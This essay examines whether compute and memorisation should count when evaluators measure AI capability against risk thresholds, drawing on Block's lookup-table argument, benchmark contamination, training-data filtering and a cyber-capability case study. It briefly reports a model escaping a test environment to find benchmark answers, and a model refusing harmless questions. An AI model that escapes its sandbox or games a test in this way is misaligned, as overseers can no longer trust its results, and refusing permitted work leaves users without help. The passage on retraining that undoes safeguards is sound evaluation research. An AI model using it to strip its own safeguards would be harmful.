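# Should compute and sample efficiency count when measuring AI capability for risk thresholds?

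## The question and the terms needed to ask it

A risk threshold is a stated level of capability, or of a proxy for it, at which an AI developer or government requires safeguards, reporting or a halt. To apply a threshold, an evaluator has to measure the AI system, and the result depends a good deal on how much computation the evaluator lets it use.

Suppose two AI systems each find an unknown flaw in the software that runs a city's water supply and write a working program to exploit it. One uses ten dollars' worth of computation and the other uses ten million dollars' worth. They are equally capable if capability means being able to do the task at all, but usually not if it means being able to do it with the money a particular person or group has. Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to decide whether a success that took brute force, stored answers or an enormous amount of computation should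 count for less than one achieved cheaply.

### What a threshold triggers and how a model crosses one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as an if-then commitment. If tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer brings in tighter security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring. Developers publish such commitments in safety frameworks, and some commit to more than safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, had a Critical level at which the company would halt further development until its protections met a higher standard.

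*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses "risk threshold" more narrowly, for a limit on risk itself, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. In US aviation, for example, a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, so the paper advises companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds. Capability then serves as a proxy for risk, and is itself measured indirectly through test scores. The paper would use training compute only as an early filter, much as the EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations to pick out models for stricter rules.

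The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an industry body's account of current practice, describes the steps from a score to a judgement. Evaluators first work with specialists to describe how a particular harm could come about. They then compare the new model with earlier ones on benchmarks, which are standardised tests. A model that scores consistently below one already judged safe needs little further attention. If it scores higher, the evaluators look at bottlenecks, the skills whose absence currently stops people from causing the harm. Laboratory technique may be a bottleneck for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. If novices with the model's help still perform well below expert level, that is evidence that the bottleneck remains. The most direct test is a simulation in which novices attempt a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and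 some without, and the evaluators compare how often each group succeeds.

Evaluations rarely give a clear result. Evaluators may add error margins, and they allow for better techniques that outsiders discover after release. The decision often depends on what they cannot rule out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

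The result of a capability test depends partly on how much evaluators spend on elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through better prompts, added tools, further training or more computation. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching that effort to what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. The same model would then need different tests for a novice working alone and for a state weapons programme. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. The resources have to match because an evaluator with a thousand dollars to spend and one with twenty million would disagree about the costly system in the water-supply example, even if the threshold described the task exactly.

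### Tokens, training and inference

Language models read and write text in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the USCC, a US commission on China, wrote for Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable" split into "un", "believe" and "able". AI companies often charge by the token. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) puts the price of one small model, GPT-5.4 Mini, at $0.75 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. At the output price, ten dollars buys about 2.2 million tokens and ten million dollars buys about 2.2 trillion.

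Models process tokens through arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to make a model. The largest share has usually gone into pretraining, in which the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then refine the model, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they do not. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

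Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting held-out text before any later refinement. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers can track perplexity on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks become useful.

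Inference compute is the computation used when the finished model works on a task. It has become a second way to improve performance, because recent models do better when they can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Training and inference compute partly substitute for each other. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or roughly 25 times as much. This substitution has limits, since performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Still, the cost of running a task leaves out what the developer spent beforehand, and the system that needs ten million dollars to perform the task may simply have cost less to train.

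### Two meanings of sample efficiency

Writers on AI use "sample efficiency" for two properties, and a system can have one without the other. Learning efficiency is how few examples or trials a system needs to learn a new skill. Attempt efficiency is how few tries a finished system needs to succeed at a task.

*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) mentions a neural network that learned chess from move values an engine had calculated by search. The network can play strongly without searching when it chooses a move. It might have needed a vast number of examples to learn this, which testing its play would not reveal. By contrast, a person might learn the rules of a new card game in ten minutes and then lose the next thirty hands.

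Attempt efficiency depends on the probability p that a single try succeeds. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Sunehag compares a model that succeeds on one try in ten with a model that succeeds on two in five. For a 90% chance of at least one success, the weaker model needs 22 tries and the stronger one needs 5. A record of only whether each model ever succeeded would show no difference. The calculation also assumes that successes can be distinguished from failures, which is easy when the task is to open a locked file and much harder when it is to design a pathogen.

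### Brute force, memorisation and vast compute

People who doubt that a machine earned its success tend to attribute it to brute force, memorisation or sheer computing power, often without distinguishing between them.

Brute force means generating many candidate answers with little guidance and keeping those that pass a check. In Sunehag's example, a program searches for a secret string of n bits by testing every string in order, which takes up to 2^n tests, or about a million for 20 bits. Each correct bit given as a hint halves that number, so ten hints reduce it to about a thousand.

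Memorisation means reproducing stored answers or text without a method that carries over to changed cases. Suppose the task is to write a program that computes some function, and an examiner checks the program on a handful of inputs. A program that only stores the right outputs for those inputs will pass, but it will return a wrong answer on an input the examiner did not try. Such a program uses almost no computation, so it would get a very high score under a measure that penalises heavy computation.

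A very large bill also doesn't show that the work was blind. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time when a smooth outside force is applied. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. Blind enumeration could not have found a proof with that many tokens, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 sequences of just three tokens, thousands of times the number of tokens in the entire run. At GPT-5.4 Mini's price, that much output would cost about $585,000, well under $10 million.

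### Four ways of counting

An evaluator who knows what a system achieved and what resources it used can combine the two facts in different ways. The table shows four, with the result each would give for the two systems that attacked the water supply.

| Way of counting | What it reports | Result for the two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Peak measure | The best performance at any budget, with no charge for cost | Level |
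| Fixed-budget measure | Performance at one stated budget | At $1,000, only the cheap system passes; at $20 million, both do |
| Efficiency-weighted measure | A score that falls as the resources used rise | The cheap system scores higher |
| Performance curve | Performance as a function of budget | One curve rises at $10, the other at $10 million |

Nobody can test a system at every budget, so a peak measure is always an estimate. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that if performance is still rising when the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to about 14.

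A fixed budget makes comparison easier, but the results depend on where the evaluator sets it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which scores security agents against their costs, gives no points on one of its benchmarks for attempts that cost more than $0.80 in total. Spending more did not reliably help on that benchmark. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, used roughly a tenth as many tokens as the DeepSeek agents it beat.

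The formula used to weight scores by efficiency can affect the result more than the data does. In the water-supply example, the cheap system scores a million times better if we divide each success by its cost in dollars, but seven times better if we divide by the base-10 logarithm of that cost. Neither figure follows from facts about water supplies or attackers.

The curve avoids that choice by keeping all the information, which is why *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should report capability as a function of inference compute. Evaluators then lose a simple ranking, because one system may do better on a small budget and another on a large one, in which case, as Sunehag shows, neither dominates the other. A threshold still requires a yes-or-no answer, so someone has to decide which part of the curve counts.

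### Measuring intelligence and measuring potential harm

A measure can be used to assess how intelligent a system is or what harm it could do. Theorists of intelligence disagree about whether to count computation. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence scores an agent across many environments, regardless of how much the agent computes. Sunehag, by contrast, holds that a system that reaches the same level with less work understands the task better. François Chollet's measure concerns the resources a system needs to acquire a skill, which is closer to learning efficiency.

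Potential harm depends partly on facts outside the system, such as who would want to use it, what they can spend and how often they would need to succeed. Ten million dollars pays for one run of the costly system or a million runs of the cheap one. McFadyen and colleagues read the high end of the performance curve as indicating what well-resourced actors could achieve, and the low end as indicating how accessible a capability is to people with fewer resources. Whether expensive success should count for less may depend on whether the aim is to measure intelligence or to estimate harm.

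## Lookup tables: right answers without reasoning

Philosophers distinguished giving right answers from being intelligent long before language models existed. Their standard example is an imaginary machine that can hold a good conversation on any subject just by looking up each reply in a stored list. Most people who hear about the machine deny that it is intelligent, but if the list contained instructions for an attack, those instructions would still work.

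A lookup table stores values so that nobody has to work them out again. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives the example of the multiplication tables that children learn by heart. A child who memorised all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers could recall any of them instead of calculating it.

### Block's machine

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Shannon and McCarthy (1956), in *Automata studies*, objected that one could in principle design a machine that stores an arbitrarily chosen response to every possible input. With a suitable "dictionary", this machine would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the ordinary meaning of the word. They thought a definition had to include something about how the machine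 arrives at its responses.

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), turned this remark into a full argument. He first improved the definition of intelligence he wanted to attack. If intelligence just means passing the test, it depends on how gullible the judges are. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, picked out words such as "father" and returned a psychiatrist's stock questions, and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The definition also wrongly excludes people who are paralysed or playing dumb. Block therefore used a stronger version, which defines intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

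He then described a machine with that capacity. There is an enormous but finite number of strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour. A very large team goes through them and records on tape those that read as a conversation in which the second speaker replies sensibly. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. A tidier version stores a branching tree, with one reply to each remark the interrogator could make at each point. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster".

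The argument runs as follows:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever an interrogator types, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The tape machine is logically possible, and it has the capacity for conversations of any length fixed in advance.
3. The tape machine is not intelligent.
4. So the capacity is not sufficient for intelligence, and the definition is false.

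Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing behind it, because a person could have exactly the same capacity as the machine and, unlike the machine, be intelligent. He calls this view psychologism. It allows for intelligent beings that don't think as humans do, such as Martians with quite different mental machinery, as long as that machinery isn't the same kind as the tape machine's.

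The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Block supports with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are playing each other. Jones's moves are brilliant, but we learn nothing from them about his own ability. Similarly, the tape machine repeats replies that people wrote.

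This suggests that the conversation does display intelligence, but that the intelligence belongs to whoever built the table. Block agrees that all the intelligence the machine exhibits is that of its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun and put it there. He denies that the same holds for every machine people build. If programmers gave a computer general methods for learning and solving problems, its solutions would be its own, much as a child's thoughts belong to the child and not to the parents.

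The reply explains where the good answers came from, but it can't be the whole reason for denying that the machine is intelligent. In a footnote, Block imagines that the same table arose by cosmic accident, without a builder. He thinks it would be just as unintelligent, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary sort. He admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing consists of, so the third premise rests on a strong intuition about a clear case rather than on a theory of intelligence.

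### How large the table would be

An hour's conversation at 100 words a minute contains 6,000 words. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, or 10^4, there are (10^4)^6,000 = 10^24,000 possible word sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Even a table of every 20-word sequence would have (10^4)^20 = 10^80 entries, so each entry would have to be stored in about one atom.

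Nearly all those sequences are gibberish, so the figure is too high for a table of sensible conversations. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, assumes that English carries about five bits of information per word, equivalent to choosing among 32 equally likely words each time. That gives 32^6,000, or about 10^9,000, conversations. The tree version also saves space by storing only one reply to each remark, so it branches only on what the interrogator types. If the interrogator contributes half the words, 10^24,000 falls to 10^12,000.

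Other estimates differ just as much. Block considers a figure of 10^1,500, based on a hundred sentences with 10^15 meaningful choices for each. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limits the judge to 500 characters a turn, with most words drawn from 10,000 common ones, and still counts about 10^367 possible inputs for a single turn. Fifty turns would bring that to about 10^18,350, although McDermott gives the total as 10^17,500. These differences don't matter in practice, because even the smallest estimate implies a table far too large to fit in the universe.

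*The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) observes that a lookup takes constant time however large the table is, while the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. An efficiency-weighted measure would therefore have to count the table's storage or the work of building it in order to penalise Block's machine.

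### Whether physical limits answer the objection

Block responds to the size problem by arguing that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition gives the meaning of a word, so one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute it. He also suggests that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, in which case the tapes could fit inside a human head. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot reply that Turing never offered a definition. McDermott reports that they read Turing as claiming only that in the actual world, where no such table exists, a machine that does well in the test thinks.

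Shieber concedes that Block's machine is conceptually possible and asks what a judge could infer from a pass in this universe. In the first of two steps, he infers a general capacity from a sample of conversations. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of all possible conversations, and a judge tests it on k of them chosen at random. The probability that it replies sensibly in more than three-quarters of the sample is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for a thousand, so a machine that does well on a large random sample almost certainly has the general capacity.

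For the second step, Shieber puts a generous upper limit of 10^200 bits on what the universe could store. The storage a memorising machine needs doubles with every additional bit of conversation, so it would exceed that limit after about 670 bits. At five bits a word, that is roughly 140 words, or less than a minute of talk.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) refines the estimate to about 37 seconds of conversation for a table the size of the universe. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the table reduces this to 27 seconds. A table filling a sphere one mile in radius, at a more realistic density of a terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover 5.6 seconds. Better storage would hardly help, because on Shieber's assumptions each additional second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000.

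I think this settles the practical question for an unrestricted test. Anything that talks sensibly for an hour about whatever an unpredictable judge brings up is not a table of that kind. Shieber adds that this doesn't prove the thing is intelligent, since another argument against the test might succeed. The result also depends on the judge being free to choose the topics, because physics rules out a table of all conversations but not a table of answers to one predictable examination, which could fit on a sheet of paper. Shieber compares a restricted test to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays with topics that the system's makers have prepared.

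Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, draws a different lesson from the table. Because the table is finite, some program must pass the test, so nobody can use limits on what is computable to show that machines can't pass. The dispute has to be about whether the resources needed grow polynomially or exponentially with the length of the conversation. If they grow as the square of the length, which is polynomial, a conversation twice as long needs four times as much. The table grows exponentially, so doubling the conversation squares the number of entries, from 10^24,000 to 10^48,000.

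Several philosophers have inferred that a compact program that passed the Turing test would have to contain representations of concepts and some ability to learn and reason, since nothing else could explain how such a small program passed. Aaronson finds this interesting but is reluctant to conclude that a program would be conscious *because* it was efficient. His caution seems right to me for intelligence too, since a system's small size can be good evidence that it reasons without being part of what reasoning is.

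David Dowe and Alan Hájek would add the requirement to the test itself. As McDermott summarises their proposal, a program must also be of reasonable size, so that it has compressed information about the world. (Others have since built compression into formal measures of intelligence.) This would exclude Block's table. Daniel Dennett had suggested a similar amendment to Block, that the system must respond sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. Block replied that adding a condition on how the system works would concede his point that behaviour alone isn't enough. He also objected that the condition might exclude people, since human brains may only postpone the explosion for long enough to get through ordinary life.

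Shieber thinks the condition is less of a concession than Block supposes. It precisely requires that the system has not memorised its replies, and a judge can check this from outside with a long enough test. Block and Shieber are largely answering different questions. Block is right that the concept of intelligence involves more than a list of inputs and outputs, but behaviour can still give overwhelming evidence about what lies behind it, as Shieber argues.

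### Whether it is only a table

McDermott rejects the third premise. He asks us to accept the possibility that a computer could run an accurate model of Aunt Bertha's mind, leaving aside whether it would be conscious. The model works in a loop in which it reads a remark, updates its beliefs and replies. Compilers, the programs that translate software into machine instructions, often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, which means writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the test lasts an hour and the judge can type only finitely many things, a compiler with unlimited space could unroll the whole loop into a huge set of if-statements, one for each possible history of the conversation. The result would be equivalent to Block's table.

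Each step in this process is mechanical and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. McDermott finds no plausible step at which the program stopped being intelligent. He concludes that if the original model had mental states, the table does too.

I don't find this fully convincing. Two things can differ even without a sharp boundary between them. Removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into a non-heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Also, to fill in the table, the compiler has to compute how the model would respond in every possible conversation. All the reasoning happens at that stage, and the finished table is only used to look up the results. Block could accept the whole construction and say that McDermott has replaced the team of programmers with a computer.

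The argument complicates a compression requirement. A table generated from a compact model has a short description, namely the model and the rules for unrolling it, even if the table itself would be too large to fit in the universe. Anyone who requires compression has to say whether the stored object must be compact or only its shortest description. McDermott's table could meet the requirement only if it applies to the shortest description, because the stored table is not compact.

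McDermott also warns that a few tricks would not shrink Block's table to a practical size. Suppose the judge says, "My name is Pradeep", and later asks for the name. A pure table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio and every other name. A programmer can merge them by storing the name in a variable. But a programmer who makes enough such changes, and gets them to work together, is doing ordinary artificial intelligence research rather than compiling a list of replies.

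So Block's example is a successful objection to defining intelligence as a capacity to produce the right outputs. But it gives little reason to suspect that a system that does well on varied and unpredictable questions is a lookup table, because no such table could exist.

### Whether equal outputs mean equal danger

People who set risk thresholds are worried about harm, and here the table seems to deserve no discount:

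1. How much harm someone can do with a system depends on the system's outputs.
2. The table gives the same outputs as a system that reasons.
3. So the table is as dangerous as the system that reasons.

The first premise is close to true. If one of Jones's copied moves wins a game, the opposing grandmaster loses whether or not Jones understands the move. A program that shuts down a city's water pumps does the same harm whether its author worked it out or copied it. But "outputs" has to include when they arrive and what they cost. McDermott notes that even Aunt Bertha's table needs a stored delay for every character, because a judge would notice if she divided 40,803 by 203 instantly. Timing matters more to an attacker, because the same exploit does no damage if it arrives a week after the operator has repaired the flaw.

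The second premise is true of Block's machine because Block stipulates it, and only within the limits he sets. The match ends when the hour ends, and it can also fail when the world changes. Block considers the objection that a table recorded last year would contain nothing about this year's news from the Middle East. He answers that an intelligent person could be equally ignorant, and that the programmers could simulate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for twenty-five years. That is a fair point about intelligence, but an attacker with a stored exploit for last year's pump software has a problem if the operator has installed a new version. A system that reasons might study the new version and find another flaw, while the table can provide one only if someone has already recorded a response to software that didn't yet exist.

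In principle an exhaustive table would contain that response too, since an interrogator could type in the new code, but any table people could actually build would have gaps. An evaluator who tried both systems only on last year's software would see identical results and might wrongly conclude that they were equally dangerous. This is the same problem as Shieber's cooked demo, and the remedy is to test on cases the builders could not have prepared for. Whether trained models pass tests by memorising answers is an empirical question that the thought experiment can't settle.

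The effort of building the table also matters, because a table is a threat only once somebody has found the answers and written them down. McDermott points out that among all possible tables, one prints a proof or a counterexample for any mathematical conjecture a person could type in. Nobody could use it, because nobody could pick it out from the tables that print nonsense. A table with a working attack on every computer in the world "exists" in the same sense, and it endangers no one for the same reason. No attacker could ever have the resources to build Block's table.

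When someone does build a smaller table, the added danger comes from other people using it. The builders already had the answers, so they could presumably have done the harm without it. The table lets people who lack the builders' knowledge do the same harm, and copying the file takes almost no effort. An evaluator who ignores the resources needed to build such a table will overestimate the chance that one ever exists, but still counting those resources after a table has leaked will lead the evaluator to underestimate what a stranger could do with it.

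Block's table has to be so large because it must cover anything the interrogator might type, and most attackers don't need that. The attack on the water supply might need only one entry, the program that exploits the flaw. Longer procedures need more entries. If a procedure has ten steps and each can turn out in five ways, there are 5^10, or about 9.8 million, possible sequences of results. With a kilobyte of instructions for each, the table would be less than ten gigabytes and fit on a phone. With fifty steps there would be about 10^35 sequences, too many for anyone to store.

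Even fifty steps might be manageable if the right response depended only on the latest result, because the table would then need 5 × 50 = 250 entries. Evaluators look for bottlenecks such as a novice's lack of laboratory technique. If a fixed list covers the problems that a novice is likely to meet, it removes this bottleneck without any reasoning by the system. But if the problems interact, or if defenders change their methods in response, the novice will need help that nobody could have written down beforehand.

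An evaluator therefore has good reason to discount stored answers when the harm requires adapting to new circumstances, but little reason when the stored answer is itself dangerous. Which harms belong in which group depends on the weapon, the software and the people defending against them, so we can't learn this from Block's machine.

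## Memorised test answers and memorised hazards

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a language model's training data, the model's score overstates how well it would do on new questions, a problem known as contamination. But if the training data included a procedure for making a pathogen more transmissible, the model may be dangerous because it can repeat that procedure, just as a burglar who has memorised a safe's combination can open the safe.

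A penalty on memorisation would correct an inflated score when a model has memorised the answers to a benchmark. But it would also lower the score of a model that has memorised a hazardous procedure, and so understate what that model can do.

### How evaluators detect stored answers

The most direct check for memorisation is an overlap search, in which evaluators take long runs of words from each test question and look for them in the training data. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can rarely do it because developers seldom publish their training data. A match also doesn't prove memorisation, since the model may have seen the passage once among trillions of words and retained none of it.

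Evaluators without access to the training data can check for memorisation by writing a new test that is as hard as the old one. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and called the new set GSM1k. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little drop. The comparison only works if the two sets are equally hard, because harder questions would also lower the scores.

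A third approach is to alter a known question so that the stored answer becomes wrong. In a familiar riddle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only one of them besides him. This takes seven crossings. If the boat holds all three, the answer is one crossing, and a model that still answers seven has probably recalled the original answer. GSM-Symbolic, which researchers at Apple also published in 2024, automated this approach for school mathematics by changing the names and numbers in each problem. Models generally did worse when only the numbers changed. Those models are now two years old, so the result is better evidence for the method than for how current models behave.

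A score can also be too high for reasons unrelated to training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, mentions that an earlier model, Kimi K3, escaped a test's closed environment and found the benchmark's answers online. The options in multiple-choice tests also sometimes give away the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, a test of biological knowledge related to weapons, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

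### Single tries and consistent success

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined altered questions with repeated tries. The Google researchers wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only those that at least three of four human raters solved and at least one model on a test panel got wrong. They then wrote three variants of each by changing names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Eighteen models answered each question six times, without tools.

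The strictest score is the chance that a model gets every answer right when it tries each of the four versions four times. Kelly and colleagues estimate it from the six recorded answers to each version, and a single mistake lowers it sharply. If a model answers one version correctly five times out of six, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers contain no mistake, so its score for that version is one third. If it never fails on the other three versions, its score for the family is also one third. The table shows four of the models.

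| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct at least once in four tries at a question | Correct on all 16 tries at a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% |

Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra with a single try and 29.4 points behind with 16 tries. About 4 points of the 29.4-point gap come from Opus refusing to answer some harmless questions. These refusals count as failures here but don't measure what the model can do.

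Some drop is inevitable when a model has to succeed 16 times in a row. If Astra's errors were random, its 97.8% accuracy would give it about a 70% chance of 16 correct answers. Its actual score is much higher because it mostly misses the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right.

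Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of underlying capability, since they solve at least one question in nearly every family. This standard is generous, because it requires only one correct answer in 16 tries, on any of the four versions. A model that fails one version six times out of six seems to lack some capability, even if it can solve the other three.

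Memorisation explains little of this. A model that had stored the original questions would do better on them than on the variants, but the 12 best models' scores on the two differed by at most 4.5 points. Kelly and colleagues used a second AI model to classify the errors. It attributed 73% of wrong answers to misreading an image, and 8% to answering the familiar version of a changed question or accepting a false premise. That 8% is roughly 440 of nearly 59,000 answers, on questions the researchers had selected because models fail them. The researchers have published 112 of the questions and kept the other 432 private, so evaluators can check whether later models do suspiciously well on the public ones.

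For a risk threshold, a model's ceiling (success at least once) matters more than its floor (success every time) if an attacker can retry. Someone attacking the water supply could test exploits on their own copy of the pump software until one worked, so an unreliable model would serve them nearly as well as a reliable one. The floor matters more when the attacker can't retry. If a procedure has 50 steps and any error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it only 36% of the time. Evaluators shouldn't treat a low floor as reassuring unless the harm leaves no room for retries.

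The floor also depends on how much reasoning the evaluator allows. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

### Training models without the hazardous text

Researchers can find out how much stored text contributes to a dangerous ability by training a model without that text and seeing which abilities it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biological topics relevant to weapons. Their stronger filter removed every training document that contained at least two of those terms, which was about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final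 stage to a small classifier, which returned those it classified as harmless to the training data.

This works much like an overlap search for contamination, since both look for telltale strings in the training data. But an evaluator searches for test questions to get an accurate score, while O'Brien and colleagues removed the hazardous text to change the model.

The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP-Bio when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. When they could see all four options, they did somewhat better, but still worse than the unfiltered model. Their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not fall noticeably. Filtering therefore removed a fairly specific body of knowledge.

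The filtered models also remained resistant when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on the kind of text that had been filtered out, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Several hundred steps or fewer usually undo safeguards that developers add to a finished model. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's processing of hazardous material. Training on the same Wikipedia text did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

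The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so the computing power needed would deter almost no one. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to obtain than the computing power, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The filter failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. These models lacked the stored facts but could still read a technical passage and use it. Adding circuit breaking to the filter stopped them from doing this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

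Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used ordinary medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, scored close to chance on questions from two medical exams. When asked about common health problems, it produced statements such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". It did slightly worse on biology and no worse on other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents was equivalent to reducing computation by a factor of only about 30.

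Larger models lost proportionally more from the filtering, but they also needed less retraining to recover, as a share of the compute used to train them, so filtering may not work better at the frontier. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made recovery harder by pushing a model away from medical text during pretraining. To predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, their model needed more than 20 times as much retraining text as one trained with filtering alone.

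These experiments all used small models and harmless substitutes for the knowledge that worries governments, and WMDP-Bio tests facts, not laboratory skill. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that stored text matters. When researchers removed the text, the models could no longer answer the questions, and a good deal of retraining did not restore the knowledge.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking may depend less on stored text. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the practice tasks it used for reinforcement learning, but kept general programming. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the resulting model solved 81% of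 tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar model trained without those cuts and 33.3% for the predecessor, Kimi K3.

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over Kimi K3. This suggests that most of the skill came from general programming ability, and that material about attacks added a smaller amount. That would fit the biology results, because facts about a particular virus come from a small number of documents, whereas a program that exploits a flaw consists largely of the same operations as any other program.

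The comparison can't establish that, partly because the model may have learned about hacking before the cuts. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, with most of the difference in later training. If Kimi K3's pretraining data included material on cyberattacks, the new model could have started with that knowledge and learned to use it better in later training. In that case, 81% would overstate what a model can do without ever having seen such material.

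Moonshot also took away both experience and information when it removed practice tasks, so the 9.5 points may have little to do with stored text.

Part of the difference could be contamination. The test uses real software flaws, and security researchers often publish detailed accounts of such flaws. If the version without cuts was trained on some of those accounts, it may have memorised the answers to particular tasks. Removing the accounts would then have lowered the score without making the model much worse at attacking unfamiliar software. Testing both versions on flaws discovered after training ended would show how much this mattered.

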